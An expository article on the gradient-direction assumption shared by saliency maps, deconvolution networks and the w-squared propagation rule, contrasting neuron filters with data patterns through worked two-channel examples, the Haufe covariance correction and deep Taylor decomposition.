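# The gradient-direction assumption behind saliency maps, deconvolution networks and the w-squared propagation rule

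## Gradients, signals and distractors: the terms and the assumption

The gradient-direction assumption is that the feature a neuron or a whole network detects appears in the data along the gradient of the output with respect to the input. This gradient is the direction of change in the input that raises the output fastest. Several methods for explaining a neural network's output rely on this assumption. They start from an output, such as an image classifier's score for "cat", and work backwards through the network to assign each input pixel a number. Shown as a picture, the numbers should let a viewer see what in the image produced the score. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, argued that the saliency map, the deconvolution network (DeConvNet) and the w-squared rule all share the assumption, and that it need not be true. It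 can fail for a single linear neuron with two inputs.

### Neurons, layers and gradients

A linear neuron takes a list of numbers x = (x1, …, xn), multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products:

y = w·x = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn

The formula can include a constant term, the bias, as the weight on an extra input that is always 1. If x1 rises and the other inputs stay fixed, y changes by w1 times that rise. The gradient of y with respect to x is the list of these rates of change, one for each input, so for a linear neuron it is w, whatever the value of x.

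Most image classifiers apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU) to the output y of each linear neuron. The ReLU outputs max(0, y), so positive values pass unchanged and negative ones become zero. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs feed into the next. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) visualises networks of this form. In these networks, each layer slides a set of learned weights across the output of the layer below and applies a ReLU, and some layers then keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The last layer gives one value per class.

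The gradient of a ReLU network varies with the input, as a toy network shows. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2), and an output y = 2h1 + h2. At x = (3, 1), the hidden neurons have the values 2 and 4, and y is 8. Backpropagation passes the output weights 2 and 1 to h1 and h2, multiplies each by that neuron's own weights, and adds the results to get the gradient: 2·(1, −1) + 1·(1, 1) = (3, −1). At x = (1, 3), h1 is zero and blocks the backward path, so the gradient is (1, 1). At any one input, though, the network computes the same weighted sum as a linear neuron whose weights are the gradient. At (3, 1), that sum is 3·3 − 1·1 = 8. This is the main reason to think that facts about linear neurons are relevant to deep networks.

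Other methods also work backward layer by layer, but propagate something other than the gradient. A DeConvNet propagates a neuron's activation back to pixel space and handles the ReLUs differently from the gradient computation. The w-squared rule propagates relevance, the share of an output attributed to a given neuron or pixel. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) sets the output neuron's relevance equal to its output, then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it. If no relevance is lost at any step, the relevances of all the pixels add up to the original output.

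### A model of where the data come from

Weights describe what a neuron does with an input. Whether they also describe what is in the input depends on how the inputs arose, and so Kindermans and colleagues begin with a generative model, a formula for how each data point comes about. With the distractors written out one by one, it reads:

x = s a + n1 b1 + … + nK bK + ε

Here s is the quantity that the neuron should recover. It may be a class label, the target of a regression, or the activation of a hidden neuron before its ReLU. The vector a is the pattern, which is the change in the data when s increases by one. The vectors b1 to bK are the directions in which the data vary for reasons unrelated to s, and n1 to nK are the strengths of those variations. The strengths average zero and are uncorrelated with s and with one another. The term ε is Gaussian noise with zero mean. Each example has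 its own s, n's and noise, while a and the b's stay the same across the data set. Much of the trouble arises because a need not be at right angles to the b's.

The follow-up paper *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) defines four terms. The filter is the weight vector w, which extracts s from x. The pattern is a. The signal is s times a, the part of the input that carries the quantity s, so it is a vector with as many entries as the input. The distractor is the structured remainder, the sum of each n times its b. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applies the same model, with a single distractor, to the internal representations of vision networks, but calls the pattern the "signal direction" and s the "signal value".

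What must a good filter look like? Put the model into w·x:

w·x = s (w·a) + n1 (w·b1) + … + nK (w·bK) + w·ε

The output should be s. The first term equals s when w·a = 1. The distractor terms vanish when the filter w is orthogonal to every distractor b (w·b = 0).

Any w with w·a = 1 gives the correct output on average, because the distractor strengths average zero. The second condition, orthogonality, matters for individual inputs. If w·b1 is not zero, every example has an error of n1 times w·b1, and training that penalises squared error will push w·b1 towards zero. The last term is unstructured noise, which has no direction for w to be orthogonal to, so only small weights can reduce its effect. With a lot of noise, the best filter is therefore a compromise that meets the second condition only approximately.

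The pattern a appears once in the two conditions, as does each distractor. Neither condition requires w to be parallel to a, and w and a line up only in special cases, such as when the distractors are at right angles to the signal.

### The two-channel example

The standard illustration comes from brain imaging, where Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used it to warn their own field. Two channels record at the same time. Channel 1 picks up the brain signal of interest and, on top of it, a strong disturbance such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 picks up the heartbeat alone:

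x1 = s + d
x2 = d

In the model, the pattern is (1, 0), because a change in s affects only channel 1. The distractor direction is (1, 1) and its strength is d. The first condition, w·a = 1, gives w1 = 1. The second gives w1 + w2 = 0, so w2 = −1. With two channels and one distractor, the filter (1, −1) is the only solution.

With s = 2 and d = 5, the channel values are (7, 5) and their difference is 2. If the heartbeat d changes to −3, the values are (−1, −3) and the difference is still 2.

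Channel 2 gets a weight as large as channel 1's, although it contains no trace of s, because it is a clean copy of the heartbeat that contaminates channel 1. Suppose s and d are independent and the heartbeat's standard deviation is five times the brain signal's. Channel 1 alone then has a correlation of only about 0.2 with s, but subtracting channel 2 makes the correlation perfect. Leaving channel 2 out because it is unrelated to the target would therefore make the model much worse. The size of channel 2's weight depends on how much the copy must be amplified to cancel the heartbeat in channel 1. If channel 2 recorded the heartbeat at half strength, the filter would be (1, −2), and channel 2 would have the larger weight.

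An input like channel 2 is a suppressor variable: it has no statistical association with the target, but a model uses it to remove interference from other inputs. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, stress that an optimal model has to use suppressors where they exist. In their image classification example, a translucent watermark appears equally often on pictures of cats and of dogs, so its presence doesn't help to tell them apart. Where it overlaps the animal, it alters pixels that do matter, and a classifier could use the parts over the background to correct for this.

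Haufe and colleagues also give a classification example in which the subtraction is less obvious. The two classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so channel 2 has the same average in both, but the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. On its own, channel 1 correlates with the class label at 0.83 and channel 2 at 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92, with weights proportional to (1, 2). The uninformative channel therefore has twice the weight of the informative one, this time with a positive sign. Neither the size nor the sign of a weight reliably shows where the signal is.

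The effect also occurs in nonlinear models. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) use three inputs, x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, with a label that depends on the sign of s1 times s2. The optimal classifier takes the sign of (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3). At s1 = 2, s2 = 1 and d = 3, the gradient of that product is (1, 2, 1). The third input contains only the distractor, yet its gradient entry is as large as the first input's.

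### The assumption and its origin

The example was first used to warn about maps of the brain. Researchers train classifiers on brain recordings to distinguish two experimental conditions. Haufe and colleagues observed that researchers commonly interpreted the weights as properties of the brain, taking a large weight as a sign that the region under that sensor was involved in the task. In their extreme case, a surgeon uses such a map to decide where to cut, removes the wrong tissue and misses the right tissue. The manuscript dates from October 2013 and appeared in NeuroImage in 2014. It dealt with linear models, but Haufe and colleagues remarked that nonlinear models have the same difficulty.

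Sven Dähne, one of its authors, also co-wrote the 2016 paper that extended the warning to neural networks. Kindermans and colleagues found it striking that explanation methods for networks relied mainly on the gradient when neuroimaging researchers considered that procedure unsuitable. Their contribution was to ask what the data would have to look like for each method's explanations to be correct.

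For the w-squared rule the answer is explicit. The pattern would have to be

a = w / (w·w)

For a single neuron, the gradient-direction assumption is that the pattern a is the filter w divided by w·w. This division makes w·a equal to 1, so the assumed pattern always satisfies the first condition. In the two-channel example with readings (7, 5) and output 2, the assumed pattern is (0.5, −0.5) and the estimated signal is (1, −1), but the true signal is (2, 0). Applying the filter to either signal gives 2, so checking the output can't reveal the mistake. Kindermans and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that any direction u with w·u different from zero can be rescaled to pass that check, and concluded that the right direction has to come from the data. For a whole network the assumption is the same, with the gradient at the given input in place of w.

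The three methods are said to share it in the following ways.

- For a saliency map, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel and expected the pixels with large values to coincide with the object's location, as they would if the object appeared in the data along the gradient.
- In a DeConvNet, Zeiler and Fergus sent an activation back through transposed copies of the network's own filters in order to show "what input pattern originally caused a given activation", which puts the filter in the place of the pattern.
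- The w-squared rule of Montavon and colleagues divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their squared weights, a division that follows from moving the input along w until the neuron's output is zero and counting whatever that step removed as the detected feature.

The case is strongest for the w-squared rule, because the 2016 paper writes out the implied pattern. For saliency maps and deconvolution networks, the paper only asserts the shared assumption, in a single sentence. The gradient (1, −1) correctly describes how the two-channel neuron's output would respond to a small change in each input, since raising channel 2 lowers the output. The assumption enters only when someone treats the same numbers as a picture of what the neuron detected.

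The symbol w+ can be confusing because two papers define it differently. The 2016 paper also proposes a variant of the w-squared rule, written w+, that passes relevance only to inputs with non-zero activation. In that paper, w+ means the weight vector with zeros wherever the input is zero. In the paper by Montavon and colleagues, it means the weight vector with zeros wherever the weight is negative. For weights (2, −3, 1) and inputs (4, 1, 0), the 2016 definition gives (2, −3, 0) and the other gives (2, 0, 1). "Active-neuron w-squared rule" is a safer name for the 2016 variant. This variant keeps negative weights and squares them, so the second input in this example gets the largest share of relevance.

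## When a neuron's weights point along the signal, and when they do not

Under the gradient-direction assumption, the pattern is w / (w·w), which depends only on the weights. The true pattern also depends on how the inputs vary together, as described by their covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ contains the variance of each input, and the entry in row i, column j is the covariance of inputs i and j. Haufe and colleagues gave a formula for the pattern of any linear neuron in terms of Σ and the weights. The exact condition under which the assumption is true follows from this formula.

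### From the filter to the pattern

Take inputs with mean zero and a linear neuron y = w·x. Split the input into a part proportional to the output and a remainder r:

x = a y + r

The remainder must be uncorrelated with y, because otherwise it would still contain some of what varies with the output. Now take the covariance of both sides with y. The remainder drops out, which leaves Cov(x, y) = a Var(y). Since y is w·x, the covariance on the left is Σw and the variance on the right is w·Σw. Dividing gives

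a = Σw / (w·Σw)

Each entry of a is the slope of a simple regression of that input on the output y. Haufe and colleagues proved that, for a given filter, only one vector a meets the requirement. Using this vector to reconstruct the inputs from y also gives the smallest squared error.

In the two-channel example, let the brain signal have variance 1 and the heartbeat variance 25. The two channels then have variances 26 and 25, and their covariance is 25. For the filter (1, −1), the first entry of Σw is 26 − 25 = 1 and the second is 25 − 25 = 0. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), which is correct because the brain signal appears only in the first channel.

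For several outputs at once, multiplying by the inverse of the outputs' covariance matrix replaces dividing by w·Σw. Correlated neurons therefore get different patterns when analyzed together than when analyzed one at a time.

Whether the formula recovers the pattern of the generative model depends on the filter. If a now stands for the true pattern in that model, and the noise has the same variance in every input, then

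Σw = Var(s)(w·a) a + Var(n1)(w·b1) b1 + … + Var(nK)(w·bK) bK + Var(ε) w

If there is no noise and the filter is orthogonal to every distractor, only the term in a remains, so the formula returns the true pattern exactly. If the filter responds to a distractor, the result also includes that distractor's direction.

### When the two directions agree

The pattern has the direction of Σw, so it is parallel to w exactly when w is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that Σw = λw for some number λ. In that case λ cancels and the pattern is w / (w·w), the same as under the gradient-direction assumption.

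The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are the principal axes of the data cloud. A round cloud has the same variance in every direction, so every direction is an axis. An elongated cloud in two dimensions has only two axes, one along its length and one across it. A filter that lies along neither axis points in a different direction from its pattern.

Three kinds of data meet the condition:

- Whitened data have uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, so Σ is the identity matrix and Σw = w for every filter.
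- Data with isotropic noise, meaning equally strong and uncorrelated noise in every input, and no distractors vary most along the signal, and the best filter has that same direction.
- Data whose distractors are all at right angles to the signal leave nothing to cancel along it, so the best filter again points along the signal, with or without isotropic noise.

Whitening helps only in the whitened coordinates. Mapping the whitened weights back to pixels as a direction in the data gives Σw, the pattern. But the weights that apply to the original pixels are still w, so plotting them still shows the filter.

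Published statements of the condition differ slightly. Haufe and colleagues wrote that one can interpret filter weights directly only if the channels are uncorrelated. That is not quite enough, because if two uncorrelated channels have variances 4 and 1, the filter (1, 1) has a pattern proportional to (4, 1). The weights have the right signs, and a zero weight would correctly mean no signal, but their relative sizes are wrong. A particular filter can also match its pattern when the channels are correlated. For example, if both channels have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5, the filter (1, 1) has a pattern proportional to (1, 1). *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), which applies the formula to neural-network activations, requires Σ to be isotropic. That is the right condition for filter and pattern to agree for every filter. For a single filter,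 the weaker eigenvector condition is sufficient.

### How far apart they can be

Suppose the signal lies along (1, 0), a single distractor lies at an angle θ to it, along (cos θ, sin θ), and there is no noise. The filter must have w1 = 1 to recover the signal and cos θ + w2 sin θ = 0 to cancel the distractor, so its weights are (1, −cot θ). Channel 1, the only channel that contains signal, has a fraction sin²θ of the total squared weight.

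| Angle θ between signal and distractor | Filter | Channel 1's share of squared weight | Angle between filter and pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | (1, 0) | 100% | 0° |
| 60° | (1, −0.58) | 75% | 30° |
| 45° | (1, −1) | 50% | 45° |
| 30° | (1, −1.73) | 25% | 60° |
| 10° | (1, −5.67) | 3% | 80° |

The weights point further from the signal's direction as the distractor's direction gets closer to it. Without noise, the distractor's strength doesn't affect the weights. A faint heartbeat and a strong one lead to the same filter, because the best filter cancels either one completely.

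The signal may have almost no influence on the filter's direction. With a distractor along (1, 1), the same filter, (1, −1), is correct for signals along (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). This is why Kindermans and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the distractor largely determines the direction of the weights.

Two channels are an extreme case because a single distractor confines the filter to one line. If we add a third channel that carries signal but no distractor, the signal lies along (1, 0, 1) and the distractor along (1, 1, 0). Many filters now satisfy both conditions, and the one with the smallest weights is (1/3, −1/3, 2/3). The channel without signal holds 17% of this filter's squared weight, down from 50% with two channels. The angles in the table still apply to this filter if θ is the angle between the signal and the nearest combination of distractors. In this example θ is 60°, and the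 filter is 30° away from the pattern. Extra channels help to the extent that they increase θ.

There is also a bound that needs no knowledge of the distractors. Let κ be the condition number of Σ, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. This is the variance along the longest axis of the data cloud relative to the variance along its shortest. The cosine of the angle between w and Σw can then fall as low as

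2√κ / (1 + κ)

and no lower. To see a filter reach this value, take two axes with variances κ and 1 and the filter (1, √κ). Then Σw is (κ, √κ). The product of the two vectors is 2κ and the product of their lengths is √κ(1 + κ), and their ratio is the bound. At κ = 4 the cosine can be 0.8, an angle of 37°. At κ = 100 it can be 0.2, an angle of 79°. It never reaches zero as long as the output varies, because w·Σw is the variance of the output and therefore positive. The filter and the pattern always agree to some degree overall, even if individual entries have opposite signs.

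Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so κ is large for raw images, and κ is infinite if the data do not vary in some direction. But the bound gives the angle for the worst filter for a given Σ, and the angle for a particular filter may be much smaller. In the two-channel example with a heartbeat of variance 25, κ is about 102, so the bound allows an angle of up to 79°, but the actual angle is 45°.

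### Haufe's classifier worked through

Haufe and colleagues' classification example, with class means at (±1.5, 0), is closer to the worst case. Within each class, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30.

Linear discriminant analysis, the best possible classifier for two Gaussian classes with equal covariance, multiplies the difference between the means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. The difference is (3, 0) and the determinant of the matrix is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so the filter is

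(0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3) / 0.063 = (7.1, 14.3)

which is proportional to (1, 2). The uninformative channel 2 holds 80% of the squared weight.

The large weight on channel 2 reduces noise. When channel 1 is one unit above its class mean, channel 2 tends to be about 0.3 below its own, so adding twice channel 2 to channel 1 reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42. The class difference stays the same because channel 2 contributes nothing to it.

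Multiplying (1, 2) by the within-class covariance matrix recovers the pattern. The first entry is 1.02 − 0.60 = 0.42 and the second is −0.30 + 0.30 = 0, so the pattern is proportional to (1, 0), the direction in which the class means differ. Strictly, the formula uses the covariance of all the data, which also includes the spread between the classes. If the classes are equally common, this raises the variance of channel 1 to 3.27 and leaves the other entries of the matrix unchanged. The product is then (2.67, 0), which points in the same direction. With this matrix, κ is about 27, and the angle between the filter and the pattern is 63°, within the bound of 68°.

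### Noise and weight decay

A filter can reduce noise that is independent in every channel only by keeping its weights small. The smallest filter with w·a = 1 points along a, so this noise turns the filter back towards the signal.

In the two-channel example, if the brain signal, the heartbeat and the noise in each channel all have a variance of 1, the best filter is proportional to (2, −1), and channel 1 holds 80% of the squared weight. Scaled to (1, −0.5), this filter lets half of the heartbeat through, which adds 0.25 to the error variance. The noise from the two channels adds 1.25, so the total is 1.5. The filter (1, −1) removes the whole heartbeat but doubles the noise variance, so its total is 2, the same as using channel 1 alone.

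Although (2, −1) doesn't cancel the heartbeat, the covariance formula still returns the right pattern. The signal contributes (2, 0) to Σw, the remaining heartbeat contributes (1, 1) and the noise contributes (2, −1). The sum, (5, 0), points along the signal because, for the best filter, the heartbeat and noise contributions cancel outside the signal direction.

Weight decay, a training penalty on the squared size of the weights, has the same effect on the filter as noise. In linear regression, a penalty of strength λ adds λ to every diagonal entry of Σ before the inversion, exactly as noise of variance λ would. Its effect on the correction is different, because the penalty adds no noise to the data. The table compares weight decay with real noise when the brain signal and the heartbeat both have variance 1.

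| Noise variance or penalty λ | Filter direction | Channel 1's share of squared weight | Corrected pattern with real noise | Corrected pattern with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 50% | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 80% | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| 9 | (10, −1) | 99% | (1, 0) | (19, 9) |
| very large | (1, 0) | 100% | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |

With very strong weight decay, the raw filter equals the true pattern, and the correction makes it worse. If the heartbeat has variance 25, the corrected pattern is (26, 25), which is almost the direction of the heartbeat. Haufe and colleagues showed that, in general, as the penalty grows, the corrected pattern becomes the true difference between the classes multiplied by the covariance matrix of the data.

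They nevertheless defended regularization, because they held that the quality of the pattern depends on how accurately the filter extracts the target, whatever the filter looks like, and a well-chosen penalty improves this accuracy when there is little data. But they rejected the hope that a penalty makes the filter itself interpretable. The number of non-zero weights need not match the number of channels that contain the signal, since a filter may use few channels to extract a signal present in many, or many channels to extract a signal present in one.

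Trained networks have both noise and distractors, so a neuron's filter may point anywhere between the signal and the direction that cancels the distractors. Kindermans and colleagues took their 2017 results as a sign that distractors largely dominate in the image classifier VGG16.

### How large the error is on realistic data

Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. The mixture was 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% noise with random correlations. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, on 100 such data sets of 1,000 samples each and correlated its weights with the true pattern. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a penalty on absolute weights and 0.76 with a penalty on squared weights. After the correction, it was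 between 0.96 and 0.99. All the classifiers had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal, and these weights recurred so regularly that a significance test would have found them significant.

For real recordings the true pattern is unknown, but physics offers a check because the signal from a small source in the brain spreads over the scalp in a predictable way. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythms from a resting person's electroencephalogram (EEG) and fitted a single electrical source to each. The fits matched the patterns with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the filters with only 0.27 to 0.56.

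Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that the examples of Haufe and colleagues were special cases with a weak signal. They used five minutes of resting activity recorded by electrodes implanted in an epilepsy patient's brain (electrocorticography, or ECoG), keeping 38 electrodes after discarding the bad ones. They randomly labelled stretches of the recording as condition A or B and added a known artificial signal to the A trials, at 15 strengths and on between 2 and all 38 electrodes.

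Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda trained two linear classifiers, a support vector machine, which separates the classes by the widest possible margin, and a variant that groups the weights by electrode and favours using few electrodes. The average cosine similarity between the weights and the added signal was 0.66 for the support vector machine and 0.58 for the variant. When they averaged over time within each electrode, the figures rose to 0.84 and 0.72. Electrodes without added signal received high weights only when the signal was weak, and they rarely ranked in the top ten. Testing each electrode separately also produced false positives, but when the signal was strong. They concluded that weights can sometimes stand in for the signal, though it isn't easy to know whether they do in a given data set.

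This is evidence that the two-channel example exaggerates the usual error, but it has gaps. The electrode scores use absolute weights, so they can't be used to detect a wrong sign. They can also be high even for an uninformative map. If half of the electrodes carry equal signal, a completely flat map has a similarity of 0.71. The study also did not vary the correlations between electrodes, which determine how much the filter differs from the pattern.

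A stronger signal alone does not make the best linear filter point along the signal. In Haufe's example, doubling the difference between the class means doubles the filter's weights, (7.1, 14.3), but leaves their direction unchanged. The improvement in the ECoG study probably came from the shortage of data, since the classifiers had 116 trials with 38,038 values each, far too few to learn the background correlations well. A support vector machine's weights are a weighted sum of training trials, so a strong signal added to half of the trials dominates the weights.

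The choice between raw and corrected weights can change a study's conclusion. In a larger study, *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results*, Li, Segel and colleagues (2024) predicted the ages of 965 adults from 55,278 functional connections, which are correlations between the activity of two brain regions. The raw weights pointed to networks involved in attention and control. The corrected weights pointed to other connections, including those between auditory and visual areas, and largely agreed with a simple correlation of each connection with age. The true pattern is unknown, so the study can't show which map is right. The raw map was more reproducible, with an agreement between two scanning days of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for the corrected map, where 1 is perfect. In simulations, however, Haufe and colleagues had found patterns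 (corrected weights) more stable than filters (raw weights).

### What the correction leaves open

The formula gives the pattern of the neuron's output, which matches the pattern of the target only if the output tracks the target well. Haufe and colleagues therefore advised checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern, because any noise left in the output also shows up in the pattern. In Li and colleagues' study, predicted and actual ages had a correlation of about 0.37 when no family had members in both the training and test data. The corrected map therefore mostly shows what correlates with the predicted age, and much of that may not reflect actual age.

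The pattern also does not show which inputs the model uses. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that the corrected weights depend on the filter only through its predictions. Suppose channel 2 is an exact copy of channel 1. The filters (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all give the same output, so they all have the same pattern, (1, 1). This pattern correctly shows where the quantity appears in the data, but it is wrong as a description of which inputs the filter (1, 0) uses, since changing channel 2 alone would not affect that filter's output. The 2023 paper illustrates this with models of brain images in which large and very different areas have weights fixed at zero.

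For ordinary least squares, the correction removes everything the model learned about combinations of inputs. The filter is Σ⁻¹ Cov(x, s), so multiplying it by Σ gives Cov(x, s), the covariance of each individual input with the target. Haufe and colleagues pointed out that the model improves the prediction but that its pattern contains nothing a channel-by-channel analysis would have missed. This equivalence is only approximate for regularized models and other loss functions. The formula is most useful when there is no target to correlate with, as for a hidden neuron.

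The restriction to linear models is harder to remove. One can compute the covariance between an input and the output of any model, but covariance measures only linear relations. If y = x1² and x1 is symmetric around zero, x1 completely determines y, but their covariance is zero. Haufe and colleagues expected an exact formula for nonlinear models only in very special cases, and suggested fitting a model of the inputs given the output instead.

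Estimation adds further error. It requires only the covariance of each input with the output, not all of Σ, which for 55,278 connections would have about 1.5 billion distinct entries. But an input unrelated to the output will still, by chance, have a sample correlation with it of roughly one over the square root of the number of samples, which is 0.03 for 1,000 samples and 0.11 for 77. For scarce or noisy data, Haufe and colleagues proposed a penalty on the pattern itself that sets small entries to zero.

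### Current use

Neuroimaging researchers now call the correction the Haufe transformation and apply it routinely. In *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, Giubergia, Mascheretti and colleagues (2026) trained support vector machines to identify which of 77 children and adolescents had dyslexia, then multiplied the weights by Σ before interpreting them. The corrected weights hardly depended on how the scans had been preprocessed, with correlations of 0.98 and 1.00 on the connections that both versions used.

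Other studies use the model's predictions instead of its weights. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses the covariance of each connection with the predicted score. *Exploring the link between body physiology and cognition* uses correlations with the predictions of a stacked model, which combines the outputs of several other models. The choice matters because a correlation drops wherever a distractor adds variance to a channel. In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, the correlation of each channel with the class label matched the true pattern at only 0.87, while the covariance did as well as the corrected filters. Haufe and colleagues still considered correlations useful when a large artefact happens to covary slightly with the target.

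Research on the internal representations of neural networks uses the same distinction between filters and patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few learned features. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* treats its encoder weights, which measure how strongly a feature is present, as filters, and its decoder weights, which write the feature back, as patterns. The difference matters when deleting a concept from the activations. In Haufe's classifier, deleting the filter direction (1, 2) leaves the perpendicular direction (2, −1), which still correlates with the class at 0.79. Deleting the pattern direction (1, 0) leaves only channel 2, which has zero correlation with the class.

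## How the w-squared rule builds in the gradient direction

The w-squared rule comes from deep Taylor decomposition, the method Montavon and colleagues devised to divide a network's output among its inputs. The method compares each neuron's input with a root point, a reference input at which the neuron's output is zero, but it doesn't specify the direction in which to search for that point. Searching along the weight vector gives the w-squared rule, and this choice of direction introduces the gradient-direction assumption.

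### From an output to relevances

Suppose a function f scores how strongly an image shows a building. Montavon and colleagues illustrate the root point x̃ with a copy of the image that has a blurred building but the same trees and sky, so that f(x̃) = 0. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates the score from the gradient g of f at the root point:

f(x) ≈ g1 (x1 − x̃1) + … + gn (xn − x̃n)

Each term is the relevance of one pixel. A pixel gets relevance only if it differs between the two images and the score is sensitive to it.

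A good root point is hard to find for a whole network because the search is slow and can fail. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, also note that the nearest root may differ from the image only by an adversarial perturbation, a tiny change that drastically alters the output. Such a difference does not explain the output to a viewer. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore applies the Taylor expansion to one neuron at a time.

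The simplest case is a single layer of ReLU neurons whose outputs add up to the score, which is also the total relevance. ReLU outputs can't be negative, so their sum is zero only when they are all zero. Expanding the sum around that point gives each hidden neuron a relevance equal to its own activation, R = max(0, w·x + b). A second expansion then divides each neuron's R among the pixels.

Montavon and colleagues require that the relevances add up to the output score (conservation) and that none be negative (positivity). These requirements rule out very little. Montavon and colleagues noted that giving every pixel an equal share of the score meets both, and so does giving the whole score to the first pixel.

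### The search direction

To find a root point for an active neuron, start at the input x and move along a line with direction v, so that x̃ = x − tv. The neuron's output falls by t(w·v) along the way and reaches zero at t = R / (w·v). The step has then removed

x − x̃ = R v / (w·v)

from the input. The neuron's gradient is w all the way to the root, so the expansion is exact, and multiplying each entry of the removed part by its weight gives the relevance of input i:

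R_i = R · v_i w_i / (v·w)

The shares v_i w_i / (v·w) add up to 1 for any v that is not at right angles to w, so conservation holds for every such v. The bias b affects only the size of R.

The inputs with zero output form a plane at right angles to w, so the shortest way to it is along w. Setting v = w gives the nearest root and the w-squared rule:

R_i = R · w_i² / (w·w)

Squares can't be negative, so positivity also holds.

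In the two-channel example with filter (1, −1), the w-squared rule gives each channel half of the relevance. For the readings (7, 5), which combine a brain signal of 2 with a heartbeat of 5, the nearest root is (6, 6). Removing only the brain signal gives the root (5, 5) instead, and the first channel then gets all of the relevance. The error is larger for Haufe's classifier, where the uninformative channel gets 80% of the relevance.

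### What each direction assumes about the data

A search direction is a choice within a calculation, but Kindermans and colleagues showed in 2016 that it can be read as a statement about the data. If the part removed on the way to the root point is the signal, then the signal is R times v / (w·v), and the pattern must be

a = v / (w·v)

Whatever remains at the root point is distractor. When v = w, this is the gradient-direction assumption, a = w / (w·w). Kindermans and colleagues make the same point in their 2017 follow-up, where they say that choosing a root point amounts to estimating the distractor.

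The same translation works for the other propagation rules that Montavon and colleagues derived or adopted. The table applies these rules to the readings (7, 5), whose output is 2. For the box rule, each channel is assumed to range from −10 to 10.

| Rule | Search direction | Root point | Assumed pattern | Relevance of channels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w-squared | (1, −1) | (6, 6) | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 and 1 |
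| z | (7, 5) | (0, 0) | (3.5, 2.5) | 7 and −5 |
| z+ | (7, 0) | (5, 5) | (1, 0) | 2 and 0 |
| Box | (17, −5) | (5.45, 5.45) | (0.77, −0.23) | 1.55 and 0.45 |
| True pattern | (1, 0) | (5, 5) | (1, 0) | 2 and 0 |

The z-rule searches along the input itself, v = x, so it treats the whole input as signal and none of it as distractor. The assumed pattern therefore changes with every input, although the true pattern is the same for the whole data set. The resulting relevances, 7 and −5, are the sum of (2, 0) from the brain signal and (5, −5) from the heartbeat. The heartbeat's two contributions cancel in the neuron's output but remain in the explanation. In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues attributed the noisy look of z-rule heatmaps to this effect. They had earlier suggested that the rule is safer in higher layers, where less noise remains.

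In networks of ReLU and max-pooling layers, the z-rule gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input, as long as biases count as inputs. The toy network from the first section, y = 2h1 + h2, has hidden neurons h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = x1 + x2. At x = (3, 1), each hidden neuron contributes 4 to the output of 8. The z-rule splits the 4 from h1 into 6 and −2, and the 4 from h2 into 3 and 1, for a total of (9, −1). The gradient (3, −1) times the input (3, 1) is also (9, −1). The results match because, at each step, dividing by a neuron's output cancels that neuron's activation in the layer above, leaving only the input times the product of the weights along each path.

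The w-squared rule has no such equivalence. In this network, it splits each hidden neuron's relevance evenly between the inputs, so they get 4 each. Treating the network at this input as one linear neuron with weights (3, −1) would give them 7.2 and 0.8. The rule assumes the gradient direction separately for each neuron, so its result can differ from what the same assumption implies for the network as a whole.

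The z+ rule follows the input only where the weight is positive and keeps the other inputs fixed. It is meant for inputs that can't be negative, such as the outputs of a ReLU layer. In the table it finds the right pattern, but only because the suppressor happens to have a negative weight. Suppose channel 2 instead records 10 minus the heartbeat. The neuron now needs the weights (1, 1) and a bias of −10. With the same brain signal and heartbeat, the readings are still (7, 5) and the output is still 2, but the z+ rule gives channel 2 a share of 5/12 even though it carries no more signal than before.

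The box rule is for inputs with known limits, such as pixel intensities. It searches for a root on the line from the input to the corner of the permitted range where the neuron's output is lowest. At that corner, positively weighted inputs are at their minimum and negatively weighted inputs are at their maximum. The assumed pattern therefore depends on the limits. If the channels could range from −100 to 100, channel 2's share would rise from 23% to 47% for the same data.

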